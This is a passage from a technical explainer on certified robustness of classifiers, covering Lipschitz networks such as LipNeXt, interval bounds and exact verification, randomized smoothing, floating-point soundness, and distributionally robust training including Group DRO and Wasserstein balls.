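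The product is too large because the layers do not all stretch the same direction as much as they can. In the example, the second layer shrinks the direction that the first one stretches. An orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation, preserves all lengths, so multiplying the constants of orthogonal matrices does not overestimate the total stretch. A ReLU between them can still make the product too large because it discards negative values. Networks with orthogonal layers therefore often use activations that preserve length, such as taking the absolute value or sorting the values within small groups.

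A large margin is not evidence of stability unless $L$ is known. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary ResNet-56 whose margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network (one with $L=1$) has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. Networks must be trained to have large enough margins, for instance with a loss that penalizes every example whose margin is below $\sqrt2\,L\,r$ for a chosen target radius $r$.

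### LipNeXt

Keeping weight matrices orthogonal during training is difficult because an ordinary gradient step makes them non-orthogonal. Parseval Networks, an early design, add a penalty for departing from orthogonality, which leaves the matrices only nearly orthogonal. Other designs compute each matrix from unconstrained parameters with a fixed formula. This makes the matrices exactly orthogonal but requires evaluating the formula at every training step.

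*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. Each update multiplies the current matrix $W$ by $\exp(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a small matrix with $\Delta^{\top}=-\Delta$, which guarantees that $\exp(\Delta)$ is orthogonal. Because $\Delta$ is small, the first few terms of the series $I+\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^2+\dots$ are usually accurate enough. Once per pass through the data, the program replaces $W$ with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove accumulated error.

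LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, which image networks usually use to combine neighbouring pixels, with one-pixel shifts of some of its channels in each direction. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Standard attention, the corresponding operation in transformers, is not an option because it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

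These changes made it practical to train networks with one and two billion parameters. The table gives ordinary and certified accuracy on ImageNet. A radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) is usual in work on Lipschitz networks, and a radius of 1 is usual in work on smoothing.

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy, model for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Ordinary accuracy, model for radius 1 | Certified at radius 1 |
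|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | not reported | not reported |
| BRONet with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model for each test radius, with a maximum training radius 1.5 times as large, so no single model has both 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.

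At radius 1, certified accuracy was eight points higher than LiResNet's, and ordinary accuracy more than doubled. The gain is smaller at radius 36/255, where the larger LipNeXt beats BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images, but by only half a point when BRONet does. LipNeXt also has more than twenty times as many parameters as BRONet. More width still seems to help. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while quadrupling the depth to 128 layers added less than a point.

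### Intervals through a ReLU layer

Interval bound propagation starts with a range for each input value and calculates a range for every value inside the network. If the inputs to a linear layer $Wx+b$ have ranges with centres $c$ and half-widths $d$, the outputs have ranges with centres $Wc+b$ and half-widths $|W|d$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $W$. For a ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of the range.

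Suppose that a layer computes the scores of two classes as

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

At the input $(2,1)$ the scores $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 3 and 1, so class 1 wins. If each input value can move by up to 0.6, $x_1$ lies between 1.4 and 2.6 and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 1.6. The sum $x_1+x_2$ then lies in $[1.8,\,4.2]$ and the difference $x_1-x_2$ in $[-0.2,\,2.2]$, which the ReLU turns into $[0,\,2.2]$. From these ranges, the lowest possible value of $h_1-h_2$ appears to be $1.8-2.2=-0.4$, which is negative, so the method cannot certify the input.

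In fact, $h_1-h_2$ never falls below 0.8. The lower end of $h_1$ requires $x_1=1.4$ and the upper end of $h_2$ requires $x_1=2.6$, so the two cannot occur together. Intervals do not record that both scores depend on $x_1$.

The losses compound with depth. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) compare the two calculations for networks without activations. The smallest correct box has half-widths $|W_k\cdots W_1|\,d$, while the layer-by-layer method gives $|W_k|\cdots|W_1|\,d$. Taking absolute values before multiplying prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling. They prove that in untrained networks the layer-by-layer bounds become exponentially looser with depth.

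For example, rotating a square by 45 degrees turns it onto its corner, and the smallest upright square that contains it is $\sqrt2$ times as wide. After eight such rotations, every point is back where it started, but the interval bound is 16 times too wide. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that this growth is exponential for orthogonal layers in general. Orthogonal layers are therefore bad for interval bounds, even though they make Lipschitz bounds exact. Interval bounds are exact when all weights are positive or zero.

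Developers can train a network for interval bounds by minimizing the loss at the worst point of the output box. Mao and colleagues find that this makes the bounds much tighter but lowers ordinary accuracy. Surprisingly, training with interval bounds works better than training with more precise ones, which earlier work attributes to the more precise bounds being harder to optimize. The leading methods in 2023 combined interval bounds with adversarial training.

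### Relaxation and exact verification

A linear relaxation retains more of the connection between scores by bounding each value with a linear function of the inputs. In the example $x_1+x_2$ is always positive, so $h_1$ equals it exactly. For $h_2$, the program uses the straight line that lies above the ReLU on $[-0.2,\,2.2]$ and touches it at both ends, $\tfrac{11}{12}(x_1-x_2+0.2)$. Subtracting gives

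$$h_1-h_2\;\ge\;\tfrac1{12}x_1+\tfrac{23}{12}x_2-\tfrac{11}{60}\;\ge\;0.7,$$

which is enough to certify the input.

Exact verification removes the remaining error by considering each case separately. If $x_1-x_2$ is at least zero, then $h_1-h_2=2x_2\ge0.8$. If it is negative, then $h_2=0$ and $h_1\ge1.8$. This example needs only two cases, but a network with $k$ ReLUs of undetermined sign can require $2^k$, which is over a billion when $k$ is 30. Deeper networks tend to have more such ReLUs because they have more units and because their looser ranges leave more signs undetermined.

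Branch and bound reduces the work by splitting a case only when a quickly computed bound fails to settle it. α,β-CROWN (the α is not a failure probability), which won the 2026 verification competition, combines this search with linear relaxations on graphics processors (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). For smaller networks, it can also pass the problem to an integer-programming solver. The competition allows at most six hours for each set of problems, or 3.6 minutes per problem for a set of a hundred. A verifier that runs out of time gives no answer, even if the network is robust.

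### Comparison with smoothing

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the state of the art for perturbations measured by Euclidean length. Intervals naturally describe a different threat, in which every pixel can change by a small amount, and smoothing protects only weakly against it.

Once a Lipschitz network's layer constants are known, certifying an input takes one run of the network and one division, while smoothing typically needs thousands of runs or more. Hu and colleagues note that most evaluations of smoothing have therefore used at most 1,000 images. By contrast, Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, certified all 500,000 test examples of a dataset of numerical records, taking milliseconds for each on an ordinary processor.

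Smoothing needs only the base classifier's predictions, so a developer can apply it to a noise-tolerant model whose weights are secret. Lipschitz certificates and verifiers both need the weights. A verifier can examine an existing network as it is, but a useful Lipschitz certificate normally requires training the network for that purpose.

On ImageNet, smoothing also has higher certified accuracy at the same radius. The ResNet-50 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images at radius 1 in 2019, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt, and newer smoothed classifiers certify more. Certified accuracy never rises with the radius, so the 2019 classifier that certified 49% at radius 0.5 must certify at least 49% at 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. On CIFAR-10 the difference is much smaller. With generated training images, LipNeXt certifies 68.6% at radius 0.28, while the smoothed classifiers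 that Hedayatnia and colleagues compared reached 69.6% and 74.9% at the slightly easier radius of 0.25.

### The dispute over failure probability

Hu and colleagues argue that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, where guarantees must be absolute. An attacker who can submit the same input many times gets new noise each time. With $\alpha=0.001$, the chance of at least one false certificate in a thousand attempts can be as high as 63%.

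Accepting a slightly smaller radius makes it possible to lower $\alpha$ without the many extra noisy copies that they also say are required. In the earlier example of 99,000 agreeing votes out of 100,000, lowering $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a billion with the same samples reduces the radius only from 1.145 to about 1.13. At the lower $\alpha$, a million attempts would have at most a 0.1% chance of producing any false certificate. A false certificate would also usually overstate the radius only slightly, because very lucky vote counts are much rarer than mildly lucky ones.

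Deterministic certificates can also fail in practice, because their proofs normally assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. In single precision, for example, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ evaluates to 0 instead of 1. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network with tiny weights for which an earlier certifier computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 because of rounding. A constant of 0 would imply an unlimited certified radius.

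The certifier in that paper avoids the error by computing with exact fractions, and it has a correctness proof. Murray still found false certificates, because the network itself rounds. For three normally trained models, he found them only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none at the standard radii. He then altered the weights by adding a huge constant in one layer and cancelling it in the next. In exact arithmetic this barely changes the network, but the rounding errors remain. With the altered weights, he refuted 0.25% of certificates at standard radii for a model of handwritten digits, 2.5% for one of clothing pictures and 7.9% for one of CIFAR-10.

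Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, build networks whose hidden behaviour depends on the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to these networks. Smoothing is less exposed to rounding inside the network because its theorem holds for any base classifier, but the theorem also assumes Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate.

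For a model from a trusted developer, either kind of failure can be made very rare, and a one-in-a-billion chance of failure is hardly a reason to reject smoothing. The speed of Lipschitz networks is a better argument for using them. If an attacker may have supplied the weights, a certificate that ignores rounding is unsafe even though its stated failure probability is zero. Murray's certifier adds a bound on the rounding error over the whole ball around the input. It rejected every certificate that his search had refuted and, except on CIFAR-10, lost little certified accuracy.

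## How distributionally robust training works

Write $\ell(\theta;z)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an example $z=(x,y)$. In this notation, the aim of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}_\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big].$$

The inner maximization finds the distribution in the ambiguity set on which the current model has the highest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the model to lower that loss. If the set contains only the empirical distribution of the training sample, this is ordinary training.

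The ambiguity set determines which shifts the training prepares for. Early work used the set of all distributions with a given mean and variance, as Herbert Scarf did in 1958 to decide how much stock a seller should hold when demand is uncertain. Kuhn and colleagues point out in their 2024 survey that very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so such a set always contains implausible ones. Machine learning mostly uses reweightings of the observed data, mixtures of known groups, or Wasserstein balls.

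### Reweighting the observed data

Suppose a model has a loss of 0 on eight examples and a loss of 1 on two, so its average loss is 0.2. Now suppose an imagined adversary can give each example a weight between 0 and 2.5, as long as the ten weights average 1. The highest average loss the adversary can reach is 0.5, by giving both failures a weight of 2.5 so that together they make up half of the total weight. The eight successes share the other half, with a weight of 0.625 each.

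This worst average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that comes from finance. If no example may count more than $1/\beta$ times, it equals the average loss over the worst fraction $\beta$ of the examples. Here $\beta=0.4$, and the four worst losses are 1, 1, 0 and 0. An equivalent formula is easier to use in training:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=\min_t\Big\{t+\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ell-t)\big]\Big\}.$$

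In the example, the best threshold is $t=0$, which gives $2.5\times0.2=0.5$. The training program can minimize over $t$ and $\theta$ together, so it doesn't need to compute the weights.

An f-divergence limits the weights as a whole instead of capping each one. If $w(z)$ is the weight of example $z$, the divergence of the reweighted distribution $Q$ from $P$ is

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[h(w(z))\big],$$

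where $h$ is a convex function with $h(1)=0$. (It is the "f" in the name, but $f$ already stands for the classifier here.) The Kullback–Leibler divergence uses $h(w)=w\log w$, and the Pearson divergence uses $h(w)=(w-1)^2$. The ambiguity set contains every reweighting with a divergence of at most $\varepsilon$. For the Pearson divergence, as long as no weight would become negative, the worst average is the ordinary average plus $\sqrt\varepsilon$ times the standard deviation of the losses. The ten losses have a standard deviation of 0.4, so $\varepsilon=0.5625$ gives $0.2+0.75\times0.4=0.5$, the same result as the cap of 2.5.

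Total variation distance is the smallest share of probability mass that must change to turn one distribution into another. For distributions over a list of possible examples it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_z|P(z)-Q(z)|.$$

In the example, each failure goes from 10% to 25% of the mass, so the distance is 0.3. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a shift with total variation distance $\varepsilon$ can change the average loss by at most $\varepsilon$.

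### Why reweighting can fail in classification

With the 0–1 loss, an adversary who reweights single examples can only give more weight to the errors. Under a cap of 2.5, the worst-case error rate is 2.5 times the ordinary one, up to a maximum of 100%. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate therefore also has the lowest worst-case error rate. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that for f-divergence sets in general, worst-case error ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary error, until the worst-case error reaches 100%.

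In practice, developers train on a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss, such as cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. Even then, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, minimizing the worst-case loss can still produce the classifier that is best for the training distribution. For finite data and models with a single output score, Hu and colleagues show that every solution of the reweighted problem (strictly, every point where its gradient is zero) also solves an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss. Steeper losses penalize large errors more heavily, which makes the model sensitive to outliers such as mislabelled examples.

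They tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, with a Kullback–Leibler set of size 0.5. Reweighted training had a higher ordinary error rate than ordinary training on all eight. When they let an adversary change the proportions of the classes, reweighted training did better than ordinary training on two datasets, equally well on one and worse on five.

Despite these theorems, reweighted training can return a different classifier from ordinary training. A model with limited capacity has to fit some examples badly, and a steeper loss can change which ones. The objection is also weaker for regression, where developers usually train and test with the same loss.

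The trouble comes from the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. Hu and colleagues therefore require all examples in the same group to share one weight, so that only the proportions of the groups can change. Let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$, $R_g$ the error rate in it and $R$ the overall error rate. For a Pearson set that is not too large, the worst error rate becomes

$$R+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_g p_g\,(R_g-R)^2}.$$

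The added term measures how much the error rate varies between groups. Model B has the same error rate by day and by night, so its added term is zero. For model A, the square root over the groups is 0.3. The shift from a 90/10 mix to an even one has a Pearson divergence of about 1.78, whose square root is about 1.33. The formula then gives $0.1+1.33\times0.3=0.5$, which is model A's error rate on the even mix.

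On a letter-recognition dataset, grouping by class cut the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5%, but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%. On a satellite-image dataset, this grouping brought no gain (39.6% against 39.5%).

### Group DRO

Group DRO allows every possible mixture of $m$ known groups, however far it is from the training mix. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight falls on the worst group. The objective becomes

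$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution within group $g$. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a training algorithm for it that works with large networks. The program keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, starting with equal weights, and repeats three steps:

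1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the model with the gradient of the loss on that example, multiplied by $q_g$.

Groups on which the model keeps failing gain weight, so they influence the updates more. Training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. For convex losses, the method's error provably falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

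The experiments used three datasets in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the label. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The task in CelebA is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. The task in MultiNLI is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions. Each group combines a label with a value of the misleading feature. Training uses the group of every example, but the model does not receive it at test time.

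With standard settings, Group DRO mostly failed. Large networks can fit every training example, so the training loss was close to zero in all the groups and Group DRO had almost no loss left to reduce. On CelebA, ordinary training and Group DRO both reached 41.1% test accuracy in the worst group, despite nearly perfect training accuracy. On MultiNLI, ordinary training reached 65.7% and Group DRO 66.4%. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly, but on Waterbirds Group DRO reached 76.9% and ordinary training only 60.0%.

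The remedy was regularization strong enough to prevent a perfect fit to the training data. This meant either raising the penalty on large weights, to 10,000 times its usual value for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA, or stopping training early. A model that cannot fit all the data must make some errors, and the training objective determines which examples it gets wrong. Under the strong penalty, ordinary training fit the small groups poorly. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 40.4% in training and 37.8% in testing, compared with 93.4% and 86.7% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI the stronger penalty did not help, but early stopping raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 77.7%.

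Small groups remained harder to learn from. In the regularized Waterbirds model, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy in the smallest group and 1.0 point below in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss during training, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but by only about one point on CelebA.

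The table gives test results after tuning each method. Equal sampling means ordinary training in which every group appears equally often.

| Dataset | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Equal sampling, average | Equal sampling, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 95.1% | 88.0% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 83.3% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
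| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 66.4% | 81.2% | 64.8% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling achieves most of Group DRO's improvement over ordinary training. Group DRO leads equal sampling by 3.4 and 5.6 points, at most about twice the sampling error. Its 12.9-point lead on MultiNLI is much more convincing. In theory, some fixed set of weights can match Group DRO when the loss is convex. For neural networks, such weights may not exist, and finding them would be as hard as solving the original problem.

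Apart from sampling error, the Waterbirds model's accuracy is at least 91.4% for every mixture of its four groups. As with model B, this limit may not hold if the data within a group changes.

Researchers are still extending Group DRO. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies it to patients grouped by the clinical tests they have had. The group proportions in the training data reflect which tests doctors ordered, and may change as clinical practice does. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) combines Group DRO with differentially private training. The two aims conflict because privacy requires limiting the influence of each record, while Group DRO gives more influence to the few records in a small group. Group DRO also still needs regularization. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations,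 Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that the method ensures only a low training loss for minority groups, and that the resulting classifier can be as biased as an ordinary one.

### Wasserstein balls

A reweighted sample contains only inputs that were already in it. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that Kullback–Leibler sets therefore ignore "black swans", rare inputs that differ from all the training examples and could have devastating consequences. A Wasserstein ball includes such inputs because it allows examples to move. The Wasserstein distance of type $p$ is

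$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\|z-z'\|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Here $\pi$ is a transport plan, which specifies how much probability mass moves from each point $z$ to each point $z'$ to turn $P$ into $Q$. $W_1$ is the least average distance that the mass must travel. A bound on $W_\infty$ limits the longest single move instead. Under $W_1$, the adversary can divide the budget freely among examples. With 100 examples and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it can move every example by 0.1, or move one example by 10 and leave the rest unchanged.

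Wasserstein and total variation distance can be very different for the same change. Brightening every ImageNet photograph by one level out of 255 changes every input, so the total variation distance can be as large as 1, but each photograph moves by only about 1.5. In the example with day and night photographs, going from a 90/10 mix to an even one is a total variation distance of 0.4. If the night photographs lie about 100 away from the daytime ones, the Wasserstein distance is $0.4\times100=40$. A Wasserstein ball of that size also contains the distribution in which every colour value of every photograph has changed by about 26 levels. Training against the whole ball is wasteful if only the proportions will change. Reweighting and group mixtures are better for that case, and Wasserstein balls are better for small changes in the inputs themselves.

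### The dual formula

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, so no program can check them one by one. Duality replaces the search over distributions with a search for one number $\gamma$ and a separate search around each of the $n$ training examples $z_i$:

$$\max_{W_1(Q,\hat P_n)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z)]=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{z}\big[\ell(z)-\gamma\|z-z_i\|\big]\Big\}.$$

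$\hat P_n$ is the training sample, treated as a distribution, and $\gamma$ is a penalty per unit of distance. The adversary moves each example to the point where the loss minus the penalty for the move is highest, and the inner maximum is that highest value. The term $\gamma\varepsilon$ is the penalty for using all the movement that $\varepsilon$ allows. A larger $\gamma$ discourages movement but increases $\gamma\varepsilon$, and the minimum over $\gamma$ gives the best balance.

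It is easy to see why the right-hand side is an upper bound for every $\gamma$. Take any $Q$ in the ball and the transport plan that produces it. For mass that moves from $z_i$ to $z$, write the loss as

$$\ell(z)=\big[\ell(z)-\gamma\|z-z_i\|\big]+\gamma\|z-z_i\|.$$

The bracket is at most the inner maximum for $z_i$. The distances average at most $\varepsilon$, so the last term averages at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. Proving that the best $\gamma$ makes the two sides equal is harder, but any $\gamma$ gives a valid bound.

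The formula becomes very simple if the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. At a price of $\gamma=L$ no move is profitable, so each inner maximum is just $\ell(z_i)$, and

$$\max_{W_1(Q,\hat P_n)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z)]\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i)+L\varepsilon.$$

This is exact if the loss is convex in the input and the inputs can move anywhere. For example, for a linear classifier with score $w^\top x$, labels $y=\pm1$ and the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x)$, $L=\|w\|$ if the adversary can move inputs but not change labels. DRO then minimizes the average hinge loss plus $\varepsilon\|w\|$. With $\|w\|=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the penalty is 0.2. If only one of four training examples has a positive loss, the adversary uses the whole budget to move that example by 0.4, which raises its loss by 0.8 and the average by 0.2.

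DRO therefore explains the long-standing practice of penalizing large weights to prevent overfitting. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) describes the equivalence for linear models. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, give conditions under which it holds for a wider range of regression, classification and risk problems. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in the input, so the penalty gives only an upper bound, and $L$ is hard to compute.

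### The training loop of Sinha and colleagues

Sinha and colleagues make the dual formula usable for neural networks by fixing the price $\gamma$ in advance instead of the size $\varepsilon$. The cost of a move, $c(z,z_i)$, is the squared Euclidean distance between the inputs, and it is infinite if the label changes. In their results, $\varepsilon$ therefore limits the average squared distance. The program minimizes the average of

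$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)=\max_z\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_i)\big\}$$

over the training examples by repeating these steps:

1. Draw a training example $z_i$.
2. Starting from $z_i$, take gradient steps (15 in their experiments) that change the input to increase $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_i)$.
3. Update $\theta$ with the gradient of the loss at the resulting input.

The training loop resembles adversarial training, but it penalizes how far each input is perturbed instead of setting a fixed limit. It takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

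The method's guarantees hold only if step 2 finds the true maximum, which requires a smooth loss and a large enough penalty $\gamma$. Let $S$ be the fastest rate at which the gradient of the loss can change as the input moves. If $\gamma$ is larger than $S$, the penalty outweighs any upward curvature in the loss, so the objective has a single peak and gradient steps reach it quickly. Suppose that moving the input by $d$ in some direction raises the loss by $d+d^2$, so that $S=2$. With $\gamma=3$, the adversary maximizes $d+d^2-3d^2=d-2d^2$, which peaks at $d=0.25$. With $\gamma=0.5$, the objective is $d+0.5d^2$, which has no peak. A large $\gamma$ also means that examples move only a little, so the guarantees cover only small shifts.

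With a large enough $\gamma$, the loop approaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the training objective is zero, at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. This is as fast as ordinary training on smooth non-convex problems. The stationary point may not be the best solution.

ReLU networks do not meet the smoothness condition. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the gradient can change abruptly and no finite $S$ exists. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU). They compared the two on points in a plane labelled only by their distance from the centre, so the ideal boundary is a circle. Their method produced a symmetric boundary with ELUs and an uneven one with ReLUs. Smooth activations do not guarantee that the condition holds everywhere. In their experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the chosen penalty gave the objective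 the required shape for 98% of the training examples.

### The certificate on the worst-case average

After training, the same quantities give a bound for the true data distribution $P$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the choice of training sample, the following holds for every $\theta$, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ at once:

$$\max_{W_c(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]\;\le\;\gamma\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+e_n.$$

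$W_c$ is the Wasserstein distance with cost $c$. The first two terms on the right come from the dual formula, and $e_n$ allows for the difference between the sample and $P$. The term $e_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ but grows with the flexibility of the model and with the largest possible loss, which must be finite. The bound is tightest when $\varepsilon$ equals the average cost of the adversary's moves on the training data.

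This bounds the average loss for every distribution within $\varepsilon$ of $P$. The bound does not apply if the real shift is larger or changes which label belongs to an input. A bound on the loss has to be converted into a bound on the error rate. When a classifier gets an example wrong, it has given the true label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy on that example is at least $\ln2\approx0.69$. An average cross-entropy of at most 0.07 therefore implies an error rate of at most about 10%.

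The bound uses the true maximum in $\phi_\gamma$. If the search stops at a lower local maximum, the computed value is too small and the inequality may be false. This is a second problem with ReLU networks, and it affects the certificate even if training went well.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the full bound may be too large for security-critical use. They plot a certificate that lies above the estimated worst-case test loss for the points in the plane and for MNIST, but the plotted certificate omits $e_n$. They also suggest applying the dual formula directly to a test set, which bounds the loss for distributions near that test sample.

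Held-out data can also give a bound for $P$ with a much smaller error term. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the developer fixes the model and $\gamma$ before looking at $n$ held-out examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, then allows $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$ to replace $e_n$. With 10,000 examples and $\alpha=0.001$, the new term is about 0.019, regardless of the network's size.

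In tests on MNIST, every training method reached at least 99% ordinary accuracy. The method of Sinha and colleagues resisted small perturbations as well as or better than other forms of adversarial training, but it did worse against large ones. Resisting large perturbations requires a low penalty on perturbations during training, and with a low penalty the method loses its guarantees and becomes a heuristic like the others.

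### Choosing ε

The size of a Wasserstein ball around the training sample has to cover two things: the sample's random difference from the distribution that produced it, and any later shift. Statistical theory can bound the random difference. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) sets out the classical result. If extreme values are rare enough, the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\alpha$ when

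$$\varepsilon=\Big(\frac{\ln(c_1/\alpha)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/m}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of input dimensions (more than two), $n$ is large enough for $\varepsilon$ to be at most 1, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that depend on the true distribution. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes $2^m$ times as many examples, or about a million times as many for 20 dimensions. For images, a ball chosen this way is too large to be useful.

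The 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues explains that this rate is essentially the best possible, but that the ball does not have to contain the true distribution, because the bound only has to hold for the losses of the models under consideration. For some smoothly parametrized families of models, a size proportional to $\sqrt{\ln m/n}$ is enough, which hardly grows with the dimension. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues avoids the difficulty differently. Its ball is centered on the true distribution and $e_n$ accounts for the sampling error, so $\varepsilon$ only has to cover the shift.

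Developers often choose $\varepsilon$ by trial and error instead. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that the high-probability guarantee then no longer follows, but also that the theoretical sizes can be overly conservative. The paper derives a starting value for $\varepsilon$ from conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to calibrate uncertainty estimates. This value isn't generally a certified size either, because conformal prediction controls one quantile of the data and does not establish that the true distribution lies in the ball.

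No training sample can show how far future data will shift. Hu and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to estimate the ordinary error and the sensitivity to group proportions, then increasing $\varepsilon$ until the loss of ordinary accuracy is no longer acceptable. This bases $\varepsilon$ on how much accuracy the developer is willing to give up, rather than on how large a shift to expect. Because the certificate of Sinha and colleagues holds for every $\varepsilon$ at once, a developer can instead publish the bound as a curve over $\varepsilon$ and let users decide which shifts are realistic. Group DRO needs no $\varepsilon$, but someone has to choose the groups.

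### The pessimism objection

A large ambiguity set contains distributions that will never occur, and training against them may make the model worse on realistic ones. Sagawa and colleagues raise this objection against divergence balls, but it also applies to Wasserstein balls. With 1,000 examples and $\varepsilon=0.1$ under $W_1$, the adversary can move a single example by 100, far outside anything realistic. In the linear case above, if the model already fits every example with zero hinge loss, the adversary can approach the full penalty only by moving a tiny share of the mass very far.

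Limiting the average squared distance restricts such moves. If the limit is 0.01, the adversary can still move all 1,000 examples by 0.1, but it cannot move any single example more than about 3.2. Developers can also exclude impossible inputs, such as colour values below black or above white. If they know which proportions are likely to change, they can use groups, which allow large shifts in a few chosen directions and none in the others. Sagawa and colleagues report that Group DRO can still work well when the groups are not specified perfectly.

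On Waterbirds, Group DRO lowered average accuracy from the 97.0% of ordinary training to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4%. Suppose that a share $s$ of the usual inputs is replaced by examples from the ordinary model's worst group. The ordinary model's accuracy is then $97.0-33.3s$ percent, and the Group DRO model's is at least $93.5-2.1s$ percent. The first falls below the second when $s$ exceeds about 0.11, so Group DRO is the better choice if a shift of this kind could affect more than about a ninth of the inputs. Ordinary training is more accurate if the group proportions stay as they were in training.

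## When one guarantee implies the other

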